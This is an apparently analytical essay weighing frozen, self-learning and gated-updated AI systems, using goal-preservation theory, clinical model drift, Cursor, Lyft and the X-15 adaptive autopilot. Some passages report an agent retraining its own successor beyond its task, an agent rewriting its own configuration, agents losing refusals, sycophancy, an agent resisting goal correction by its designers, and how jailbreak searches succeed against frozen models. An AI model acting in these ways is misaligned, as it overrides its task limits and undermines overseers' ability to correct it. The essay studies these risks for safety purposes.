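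The post covers most of the difficulties. No real system is completely open-loop, two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, and a language model with fixed weights closes the loop when it uses memory. People also keep improving open-loop systems. One reader added that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, with engineers limiting how far, how fast and in which direction a system can adjust. Closed loops can therefore be manageable when the limits are tight and the task is narrow.

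The post draws a comparison with a nuclear "dead hand", a device that launches missiles without a human decision. Such a device is terrifying even if it learns nothing, so the comparison is a good argument for requiring human approval of drastic actions by both static and learning systems. Learning adds a separate problem of speed, because a five-hour update cycle can replace a version before anyone has finished examining it.

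Sheth and colleagues want safety research to come before the large-scale deployment of open-ended agents, which keep producing new ideas or behaviour without a fixed objective. They define a system as open-ended if an observer who stops watching it finds some of its later outputs harder and harder to predict, while an observer who keeps watching predicts them better. They conclude that such a system can pass an alignment check and later fail it. As they acknowledge, this doesn't follow from the definition alone. A program that composed new piano music forever, for example, would be open-ended but harmless.

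The definition supports continued monitoring more directly than delay, because an observer who keeps watching has the advantage. The case for delay depends more on how bad the failures could be and on incidents such as the deleted email.

### A proof that learning from data is safe

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) distinguish learning from data, where a system studies a fixed collection of examples, from learning from experience, where it acts and receives rewards. They claim to prove that learning from data is safe. They call learning from experience in the real world "not safe categorically" and want more research before anyone allows it.

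Their main worry was a product that developers train on data, release once it is good enough, and then improve through rewards while it is in use. They imagined a fleet of self-driving cars rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the speed limit. One day all the cars stop. The passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at exactly the speed limit. This scores very well because the rewards don't include carrying passengers.

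The proof depends on how the paper defines safety. A verifier takes a sequence of states of the world as input and outputs whether it is acceptable. When a model learns from data, each state is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is the correct answer. The model's answer is an action, which is not part of the verifier's input. Changing the model changes only the actions, so if the states were acceptable before, they remain acceptable.

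This establishes little. Suppose x is a patient, y is the right dose of a drug, and the action is the dose that the model recommends. A model that always recommends a lethal dose passes, because the verifier receives only the patient and the right dose. The developers could include the model's recommendation in the state, but then the states would depend on the model and the proof would no longer work. Harm that appears after release doesn't count against the model either, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues classify it as misuse or as a "butterfly effect" that any technology might have.

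The theorem establishes only that a system can't learn to manipulate the world during training if its actions have no effect on its training data. Whether a system's actions affect its training data is a useful distinction, but it is different from whether the system is static or self-learning. A weather model that retrains every night on new measurements keeps learning after release, yet it has no influence on the weather. A frozen model may have learned from rewards in a simulator before release, where its actions did affect its training data.

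The paper's second theorem, which applies to simulators, amounts to the rule of three. If people watch enough simulated runs and approve all of them, they can be confident that few runs are harmful. This assumes that people can recognize harm when they see it. The paper gives a counterexample of a chatbot that makes people happier by slowly making them less intelligent, which people reading the conversations might not notice.

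Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the theorem can't make real-world learning safe because the test runs could themselves do damage. Their warning is sensible, but they don't prove that all such learning is unsafe. For example, Cursor's tests between versions of Composer provide some of the protection that a simulator would.

### Why an agent might keep its goals

The best-known reply is that a capable agent would protect its goals from change. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it, so the agent has a reason not to change it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) showed that, under some common assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions, the formal statement of their goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt,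 Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed when the argument holds.

They imagine a chess program that finds a bug allowing it to rewrite its goal so that every outcome gets the maximum score of 1. Suppose it currently wins 60% of its games, and would win 5% if it stopped caring about chess. Everitt and colleagues consider three ways that it could evaluate the rewrite:

| Type of agent | How it judges the future | What it does |
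|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | Rewrites its goal, since 1 beats 0.6 |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | Sees no difference, so it may rewrite its goal by accident |
| Realistic | By its current goal, taking account of how the rewrite will change its actions | Keeps its goal, since 0.6 beats 0.05 |

They prove that a perfectly rational agent of the realistic type makes only harmless changes to itself.

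The theorem answers less of the original argument than it seems to. In its framework, ordinary learning methods don't count as self-modification, because the agent follows one fixed procedure while its responses change. The theorem therefore applies to changes that an agent chooses and doesn't cover goals that shift because a developer's software updates the weights. It also doesn't settle the argument about reflection, because an agent whose values conflict may have no single utility function to preserve.

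The theorem also requires perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may choose any option whose value is within ε of the best. Such agents discount the future, so that each step of delay multiplies the value of an outcome by γ, a number slightly below 1. A loss of L that begins t − 1 steps from now counts as only γ^(t−1) L today, so the agent can accept a self-modification that will eventually cost

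L = ε/γ^(t−1)

up to the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that maximum is 100. The worst-case loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500, and after roughly 920 steps it is everything.

Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. An agent that chooses perfectly but misjudges people's values by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 2 out of 100, and the loss doesn't grow over time. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, for agents that can modify themselves without limit and that nobody can correct. Still, all real systems choose imperfectly, so goal preservation offers no guarantee for them.

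Goal preservation is reassuring only if the agent's goals were right to begin with. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers if they had specified the wrong goal and wanted to change it. If its designers meant it to keep learning what people value, it might change itself so that it no longer learns.

### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

Many accounts of catastrophe involve an AI that improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself again, and soon becomes impossible to control. Salib argues that this is less likely than people assume. In his view, an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons it would threaten humans, so the original may act as if it had reasons to avoid improving itself.

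An AI that makes paper clips by bending metal might be rewarded in training for making clips but learn to value bending. If it trains a more capable successor on the same reward, the successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and learn to value casting, which would be a disaster by the original's standards. Copying the reward doesn't preserve the original's goal, and the original can't copy the goal itself because it doesn't know how its own weights represent it.

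Whether an AI would foresee this depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and making a successor share its goals. Salib rates three of the six possible orders as highly dangerous. In all three, the AI learns to control its successor's goals before it recognizes the risk. Salib thinks the most likely order is that the AI recognizes the risk first, then learns to improve itself, and learns to control its successor's goals last. It would then hold back from improving itself for a long time.

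This argument is about hypothetical systems and has no experiment behind it. Irregular's coding agent is a small piece of evidence against it. The agent was told only to fix an application, and it retrained the model that future copies of itself would run on. That was a narrow repair, far from runaway self-improvement, but the agent apparently didn't treat a changed successor as a threat. An AI's reluctance also matters little if its developers do the retraining.

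Salib's argument also supports the first premise, since it holds that an AI should hesitate to train further only because more training is likely to change its goals. Anyone who finds this convincing has a reason to worry about systems that train continuously, whether or not those systems choose to.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubts that strongly self-modifying agents would be worth building. He expects AI to speed up AI research through many separate tools and services, with people guiding the work, so rapid improvement doesn't require any agent to rewrite itself. Vehicles, for example, can pool their experience for central training instead of each learning alone. He expects that by the time self-modifying agents become easy to build, other systems will already provide what those agents could offer.

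This is a forecast about usefulness, and the evidence on it is mixed. Cursor's central training on pooled feedback fits Drexler's picture well. But the learning assistants that Das and colleagues tested completed more tasks than their frozen copies, which gives developers a reason to let individual agents change themselves. Those agents edited only their instructions, memory and tools, which is much milder than the self-modification Drexler has in mind.

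### Bad goals that a frozen system keeps

Freezing a system prevents later rewards and its own edits from changing its goals, whether those goals are good or bad. The AI that collected too many keys had learned the wrong goal by the time its training stopped, so a frozen copy would waste effort on spare keys in every similar environment. More training in those environments might have corrected the goal if the wasted effort reduced the AI's reward.

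That condition matters because feedback can correct a bad goal only if the goal leads to bad scores. ChatGPT's users rated flattery highly, so more of their feedback would probably have worsened a model that already tended to flatter users after training. Correction may also have to come early because, if Everitt and colleagues are right about realistic agents, a system that understands how retraining would change its goal has a reason to prevent it, and freezing its weights doesn't remove that reason.

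## How a fixed system becomes less safe without changing

Freezing a system keeps its behaviour the same, but the consequences of that behaviour also depend on who uses the system, what data reaches it and who attacks it. In the bound on failures in use, 3/n + q + δ, freezing keeps δ at zero, but q, the share of requests unlike anything in the tests, can still grow every month.

Behdin and colleagues make the fullest case against freezing in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They criticize the usual practice in reinforcement learning of training a system and then freezing it. Their argument covers what they call measurable deployment, where the world is too complex for the system to master but the system still receives a reward signal after release. They argue that the best system under those conditions never stops learning. They exempt cases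 like a checkers program that has solved the game and has nothing left to learn.

### Four kinds of change after release

Behdin and colleagues list four reasons why a fixed system's surroundings don't stay the same. Medicine has examples of all of them.

A system's actions can change the world. For example, doctors who see a high risk score may treat the patient earlier, which changes the outcome the score predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this as an under-recognized threat to such models.

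The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the system. Equipment wears out, and hospitals reorganize how they record data.

People can change what they want from a system. In 2016, international guidelines adopted a new definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review from August 2026, models that had learned the old definition performed erratically against the new one. This could happen even if the patients stayed the same.

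Finally, a system can encounter something its training never included. In an older example, which *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports second-hand, hospital staff had to deactivate a widely used sepsis alert during the COVID-19 pandemic because it couldn't adapt to a different mix of patients.

Behdin and colleagues conclude that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative" because a fixed system either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. There is good evidence that a fixed system does one or the other, but much thinner evidence that intervention is risky, because they don't estimate that risk. Their main objection to human-run retraining is that it ties the timing and direction of updates to what people already know. That could matter a lot for a robot exploring another planet, but it is mostly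 an objection about lost performance, so it doesn't rule out gated updating as a safety measure.

### The Rusting Pendulum

In a small experiment in the paper's appendix, an agent had to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there by applying a twisting force at the joint. In the version where the joint rusted, friction grew roughly with the square of time, plus some random noise. One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. The other used copies of the first agent's policy, taken every 30,000 steps, and did no learning of its own.

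The later copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum but got worse on the rusting one, because they had learned at low friction and never found the larger forces that a stiff joint needs. The learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The trend was the same across 30 runs, though Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

In the experiment, freezing the system did not hurt performance while the joint stayed the same, and hurt it a lot once the joint rusted faster than new copies arrived. But the pendulum has a perfect reward signal, computed from the rod's angle, its speed and the force applied. Users cannot corrupt that signal through flattery or poisoning, and a bad update only lowers the score.

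Behdin and colleagues accept that their position depends on a reward that "exists and can be trusted", and that a worn sensor could mislead a learning system. They give click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback. These are reliable counts of what people did, but much less reliable measures of whether the system did any good, as users' enthusiasm for ChatGPT's flattery showed.

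### What Cursor Tab and Lyft measured

The paper's main evidence from the real world is two commercial systems. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

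0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to dismiss far fewer. This helps programmers but has little to do with safety. A suggestion with a security hole still receives the full reward of 0.75 if the programmer doesn't notice the hole.

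Acceptance rate isn't even a complete measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company's coding assistant originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that focusing heavily on this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the suggested code users keep.

Lyft, the ride-hailing company, uses live learning to match drivers with riders. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that the system estimates V(s), the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is $225. After each trip, the system corrects it:

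V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the fare, s′ is where and when the trip ends, d is how long the trip takes, γ discounts later earnings and α sets the size of the correction. A trip that turns out better than expected raises the value of its starting point.

In 2021 Lyft switched the new method on and off for a month across all its regions. While it was on, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimates that the method adds more than $30 million a year in revenue.

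Behdin and colleagues write that these experiments validated safety as well as performance. But the results Azagirre and colleagues report cover only service and money, not accidents or any other harm. The experiments also compared the learner with Lyft's older matching method, which didn't look ahead in this way. Nobody compared the learner with a frozen copy of itself, so the results don't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of learning live.

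Lyft's system is also about as easy to interpret as a learning system can be. Engineers can draw its estimates on a map of San Francisco and see whether they make sense. The company rejected deep learning for this job because it wasn't transparent enough, and Azagirre and colleagues still say it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself. Their success is encouraging for similarly narrow learning systems, but we can't infer much from it about an agent that rewrites its own instructions.

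### Medical models that nobody updated

The best measurements of decay come from hospitals, where patients' later diagnoses show whether a prediction was right. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time.

The study distinguishes discrimination from calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens, so that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to be ill. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope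 means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUROC before release | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before release | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| 30-day risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A slope of 0.69 is a large error. If the sepsis model estimates one patient's odds at nine times another's, the true ratio is about 9^0.69, or 4.6. Hospitals set alerts to go off above a certain risk, so wrong risk estimates cause false alarms, missed patients, or both.

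The sepsis model's calibration also failed before its ranking of patients did. In the first six months, its calibration slope had already fallen to 0.86, while its AUROC had slipped only from 0.80 to 0.79, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have seen almost nothing wrong.

Calibration got worse mainly as more inputs were missing, late or unavailable, for example when a laboratory result was still pending as the model made its prediction. Changes in the patients explained little of the decline. These are associations, so they don't prove the cause. But if late data is the problem, the hospital should probably repair the data feed, because a model that retrained itself to cope with missing results might only hide the fault.

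An alert that leads to early treatment can prevent the illness it predicted, and the records then show a false alarm. Some apparent decay may therefore be a sign that a model is working. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a study from June 2026, examines how such treatment makes decay harder to detect. A self-learning model that retrained on those records could also learn that patients helped by its alerts were at low risk, and stop flagging others like them.

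The Kopanitsa study measured predictions, not harm to patients, and the Cursor and Lyft results have the same limitation. The study also left out systems that staff retrained, so it can't show whether updating would have helped.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation using records of 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between 2018 and 2024, described in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. Their model predicts from the first nurse's assessment whether a child will need a bed. They ran it through five years of past visits in order, once with no updates and once for each of nine retraining schedules, from weekly to every three years.

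The static model's daily estimate was off by 2.7 beds in 2019 and by 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department. The model increasingly predicted too few admissions. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.5 to 1.8 beds over the same period. Most of the static model's loss of accuracy came after January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's largest COVID-19 wave.

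Over the whole five years, the average error was 2.57 beds with weekly retraining and 2.73 with monthly retraining, a difference that could be due to chance. The error was 4.08 with yearly retraining and 7.69 with none. So the model needed updating but not continuous learning. Monthly retraining leaves time for a person to test each version, and a full retraining took about five minutes of computing.

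*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, from July 2026, found a similar pattern with a model built on 2016 and 2017 data. Over the next six years, the unchanged model ranked patients as well as before, but its daily bed estimates were off by 7.4 beds on average. Retraining every six months improved the ranking slightly, and retraining every three months did no better.

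Updating a model doesn't always stop its performance from declining. In a fraud detection test, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that a static model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. The best retrained model scored 0.22 in the last period. Retraining helped throughout but didn't prevent most of the decline.

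### Old models that held up

Researchers have known about this kind of decay for years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argued that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (2024) found that every model it tested performed worse over time.

The speed of this decline varies a great deal, however. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on Hong Kong patients from 2018. A model trained on 2008 data scored an AUROC of 0.852, only slightly below the 0.878 of a model trained on 2017 data. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, which tends to hold up better over time than other aspects of performance.

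A fixed model's predicted risks can become wrong even while it ranks patients as well as before, as data from the intensive care registry of Silesia, in Poland, show. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, where all the predicted risks become too high or too low together, from structural drift, where the importance of individual warning signs changes. Many signs did change in importance between 2010 and 2020, but the changes partly cancelled out. The fitted model showed only level drift, with its predicted risks of death becoming too high. Staff can correct that by re-estimating one baseline number, a very small update that is easy to check.

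*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a November 2025 review, found that loss of calibration over 12 to 36 months appeared common, though one model stayed stable for about three years. It also found that few studies follow a model for more than a year, so estimates of typical decay are based on limited evidence.

Engineers can also slow the decay. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) notes that hospitals often can't retrain frequently because of computing costs and privacy rules. It describes a method that combines past models with a little current data to estimate a range of plausible future models, then chooses the model with the best worst-case result across that range. The chosen model is slightly less accurate today but should lose accuracy more slowly, without learning anything in use.

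### Models that nobody can patch

A fixed system can also become less safe as attackers learn more about it. A frozen language model has a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past its safeguards. Attackers know few of them at first, but they keep searching and share what they find. If nobody repairs the model, a jailbreak that works once will keep working, so the number of known jailbreaks can only grow.

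Better tools speed up the search. Suppose an automated attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

which is about 1% for 100 attempts, 63% for 10,000 and 99% for 50,000. The model is exactly as resistant to each attempt as on the day of its release, but attempts have become cheap. More capable AI models are also better at attacking other models, so the chance of success per attempt rises too.

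A company that runs a frozen model on its own servers can respond by improving the protections around it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the company's classifiers, which are separate programs that block output related to biological weapons. Anthropic upgrades these classifiers regularly. It can do so without changing the model's weights, which amounts to gated updating of the system as a whole.

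NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). The proof extends the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, don't have this protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers can't recall such a model after release, and that users can get around its safeguards through jailbreaks or further training. Someone who runs the model at home has no reason to install a classifier that blocks their own requests. UK AISI therefore stresses work before release. It considers careful selection of training data one of the most important ways to reduce the risk, and audits with full access to the model one of the most important ways to measure it.

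*You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) argues that later progress in safety doesn't reach models that are already released. Mcmurchie predicts that people in 2035 will find Claude Fable 5.2 trivial to jailbreak, while help with a biological weapon would be as deadly then as now. He describes his list of possible disasters as guesswork. The danger also depends on whether defences such as vaccines and screening improve in the meantime, but the safeguards on an old model can only get weaker relative to its attackers.

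Self-learning wouldn't solve this, because a downloaded model that learned in use would learn from whoever was running it, including an attacker. The problem is that the developer can no longer replace the frozen model.

### Three policies over one year

Fixed systems become outdated as the world changes, while learning systems can develop new faults. After ordinary work, for example, some agents stopped refusing requests they would previously have refused. An example with invented numbers illustrates how these two risks trade off and how gated updating compares with both kinds of system.

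Take a system whose error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month if nobody updates it. Count the harm in point-months, where one point-month is one extra error per hundred requests, kept up for a month. After 12 months the error rate is 2.4 points higher, and the average increase over the year is half that, so a fixed system adds

½ × 2.4 × 12 = 14.4 point-months

A self-updating system corrects its drift every month, so drift adds only 0.1 point-months each month, or 1.2 over the year. But suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that adds 20 points to the error rate until somebody finds and removes it, d months later. Twelve updates bring 0.24 faults on average, for a total of

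1.2 + 0.24 × 20 × d = 1.2 + 4.8d

Under gated updating, people test and release a new version each quarter. Drift has longer to build up and adds 3.6 point-months over the year. The tests catch most faulty versions, so each release has only a 0.5% chance of the same fault, and the total is

3.6 + 0.02 × 20 × d = 3.6 + 0.4d

| Time to find a fault | Fixed | Self-updating | Gated, quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
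| 1 week (d ≈ 0.25) | 14.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 2 weeks (d ≈ 0.5) | 14.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 1 month | 14.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 months | 14.4 | 15.6 | 4.8 |

Self-updating does less harm than freezing if people find faults within 2.75 months, but it does less harm than gated updating only if people find faults within about 16 days.

Real delays can be shorter or longer than 16 days. OpenAI acted on its sycophantic update in about three days, and people took two weeks to notice that an OpenClaw agent was rewriting its own configuration file. In Kopanitsa's study, confirmed outpatient diagnoses arrived two to eight weeks after the prediction, so a fault that showed up only in those diagnoses could easily last longer than 16 days. Methods that detect a bad update sooner would help self-updating systems most, because they have the most faults.

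The outcome also depends on how fast the world changes. If the error rate drifted by one point a month instead of 0.2, self-updating would do better than the quarterly gate whenever people found faults within about 2.7 months. If nothing drifted, freezing the system would be best, since every update would add risk without any benefit.

The gate's advantage comes partly from its tests and partly from less frequent updates. Even if the tests caught nothing, leaving each quarterly release with the full 2% chance of a fault, self-updating would do better only if faults were found within about 23 days. A developer who could apply the same tests every month would add only 1.2 + 1.2d, which is never worse than self-updating. GitHub does roughly this for its edit suggestions. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and puts each through automated tests, use by its own staff and a live experiment.

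Behdin and colleagues compare a learner with a system that declines until people step in, so their argument is strongest against the first column of the table. Their advice to treat saved models as constantly evolving, rather than as separate versions, would also make d longer. OpenAI, for example, could undo its mistake quickly because it had a separate earlier version to restore. Behdin and colleagues do recommend keeping a fallback policy, which would serve some of the same purpose.

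### When a fault can't be undone

These sums are based on the assumption that people can recover from every error, so several good months can offset a bad one. That is reasonable for bed estimates, but not if an update could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because finding the fault would no longer end the harm.

If people find ordinary faults within 20 days, self-updating adds 4.4 point-months of harm a year, 10 fewer than freezing the system. But suppose each update also has a small probability c of causing an irreversible catastrophe, with a harm of a million point-months. Twelve updates a year then add an expected 12c × 1,000,000 point-months, which cancels the reduction unless c is below about 1 in 1.2 million.

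Nobody could establish that from experience. By the rule of three, supporting the claim would take 3.6 million updates without a catastrophe, which would take about 2,000 years even for a system that updated every five hours. The figure of a million is also arbitrary, and any finite number is hard to defend for human extinction. So the yearly average depends almost entirely on two quantities that nobody can measure.

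An average also doesn't show how risk accumulates over repeated updates. If each update independently has the same chance c of going wrong, the probability of getting through n updates safely is (1 − c)^n. With c at 1 in 10,000, a system that updates monthly has a 98.8% chance of getting through ten years safely, while one that updates every five hours has a 17% chance. Smaller updates may each be less likely to go wrong, but they would have to be about 146 times less likely for the ten-year risk to be the same.

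The same reasoning can also count against freezing a model. If attackers' tools improve every year, an unpatched model may become more likely each year to help someone cause a catastrophe. An operator who runs a frozen model on its own servers can monitor that risk and switch the model off, but nobody can do this for every copy of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

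## What adaptive flight control showed

Aircraft engineers have chosen between fixed and self-adjusting systems since the 1950s. A fixed autopilot suits a very fast aircraft for only part of each flight, because the aircraft's controls work differently in thick and thin air. A self-adjusting autopilot can adapt to these changes, but its adjustments can also make the aircraft unstable. These systems are simple enough that engineers can write down their equations, prove how they will behave and check those proofs in flight.

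### Why engineers wanted self-adjusting controllers

An autopilot compares the aircraft's motion with what the pilot asked for and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Its gain is how far it moves them for a given difference. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, the autopilot overcorrects and the aircraft starts to oscillate. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports that engineers began working on adaptive control because constant gains might restrict a high-performance aircraft to a small range of speeds and altitudes.

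The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, was a severe test of this idea. It reached 354,200 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to have much effect, and then fell back into thick air at several times the speed of sound. Two of the three aircraft had gains that the pilot selected. The third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which raised its own gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held it near that point. It adjusted one number each for pitch, roll and yaw, within preset limits, so it was a very modest self-learning system.

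NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain controllers about equally in most phases of flight, but preferred the adaptive one in thin air. During re-entry, the adaptive controller damped out oscillations early, while the fixed-gain one usually hadn't finished damping them when the forces on the aircraft began to build up.

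The MH-96 also had faults that NASA knew about. Electrical noise and sharp stick movements could lower its gain at bad moments. On two flights the gain rose far too high, the control surfaces couldn't move as fast as the controller commanded, and the pilot briefly lost control in roll. Large commands had masked the small oscillations that the MH-96 used to detect when its gain was too high.

### The accident of 15 November 1967

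Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the third aircraft's last flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, an experimental probe's motor began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers hadn't considered the probe critical to the flight, so they hadn't required environmental testing of it.

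The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights for the computer and instruments, then the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers kept telling him that he was in good shape while the nose drifted to the right. Adams's main attitude instrument had two modes, and the evidence suggests that he responded to it as if it were in the other mode. He also took manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, but apparently forgot to switch off the MH-96 as he was supposed to. At 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin.

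The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down in a steep dive. After another seven seconds, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, so when one axis took up all the available movement, none was left for the other. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds into the limit cycle, and Adams was killed.

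Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. But they attribute the aircraft's destruction to the oscillation, which would probably not have occurred if the MH-96 had been switched off. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also emphasizes failures in the electrical power, instruments and flight controls, along with the design of the displays. A fixed-gain aircraft might also have gone into a spin after the same fault. The limit-cycle oscillation was more closely tied to adaptation, because the MH-96 was designed to work close to the edge of instability.

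According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only fatal accident to a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The flight record alone can't show that adaptation made the X-15 more dangerous. The adaptive aircraft had one fatal accident in 65 flights, or 1.5%. The other two X-15s had none in 134 flights, but by the rule of three that is consistent with a rate as high as 2.2%.

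### A controller with a proof

The MH-96 followed a sensible rule, but nobody had proved it was safe. An early alternative, the MIT rule, moved the controller's settings in whatever direction reduced the error, much as training adjusts a language model's weights. The MIT rule could also become unstable, especially when there was a delay between measuring the error and correcting it. Engineers therefore looked for update rules they could prove were stable.

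The simplest version has one unknown number. Let x be how fast the aircraft is rolling and u the controller's command. The aircraft follows

ẋ = ax + u

where ẋ is the rate at which x changes. The controller doesn't have the value of a. If a is positive, any roll gets faster by itself.

The designers choose a reference model, an equation for how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot's command r:

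ẋₘ = −mxₘ + mr

Here m is a positive number that sets how quickly the ideal aircraft responds. The controller applies

u = −kx + mr

and adjusts the gain k as it goes. If k equalled k* = a + m, the real aircraft would behave exactly like the model. The tracking error e = x − xₘ is the difference between them. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

ė = −me − (k − k*)x

The first term shrinks the error, and the second is the effect of having the wrong gain. The update law is

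k̇ = γex

where γ sets the speed of learning. To show that it works, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves a little like stored energy:

V = ½e² + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

V is zero only when the error is zero and the gain is right. Its rate of change is

V̇ = −me² − (k − k*)xe + (k − k*)k̇/γ

Putting in the update law makes the last two terms cancel, which leaves

V̇ = −me²

So V can never rise, and the error and the gain both stay bounded. V also can't fall below zero, which means the squared error summed over all time is finite. If the pilot's commands stay within limits, the error's rate of change is also bounded, so the error must shrink to zero.

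Suppose m is 2 and a is 1, so the right gain is 3. Damage to the aircraft then raises a to 4. With k fixed at 3, any roll doubles every 0.7 seconds. The adaptive controller raises k while the error persists, and once k passes 4 the roll begins to shrink.

This proof covers every gain the controller might reach, so nobody has to test each version separately. The FAA says in its roadmap that assurance has to cover the learning process, and this proof provides that kind of assurance. But V̇ contains no term for the gain, so the proof doesn't show that k ever reaches its correct value.

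### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

The proof assumes that the equation for the aircraft is complete. Real aircraft have slow actuators, flexible structures and noisy sensors that the equation leaves out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that very small omissions of this kind could make a provably stable controller unstable.

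In their example, the designers model the system as 2/(s + 1). In this notation, s stands for taking a rate of change, and the formula describes a system that settles with a time constant of one second. The real system is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor is a lag that decays about 15 times faster than the response the designers modelled. Most engineers would ignore it. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller adjusts two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output.

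Call the strength of the output feedback K. Its ideal value for the simplified system is 1, and it starts at 0.65. A standard stability test on the real system shows that any fixed K from 0 to about 17 is stable. A fixed controller with K = 1 therefore has a huge margin, and no limited disturbance can make it unstable. The adaptive controller gave these results in simulation, with t in seconds:

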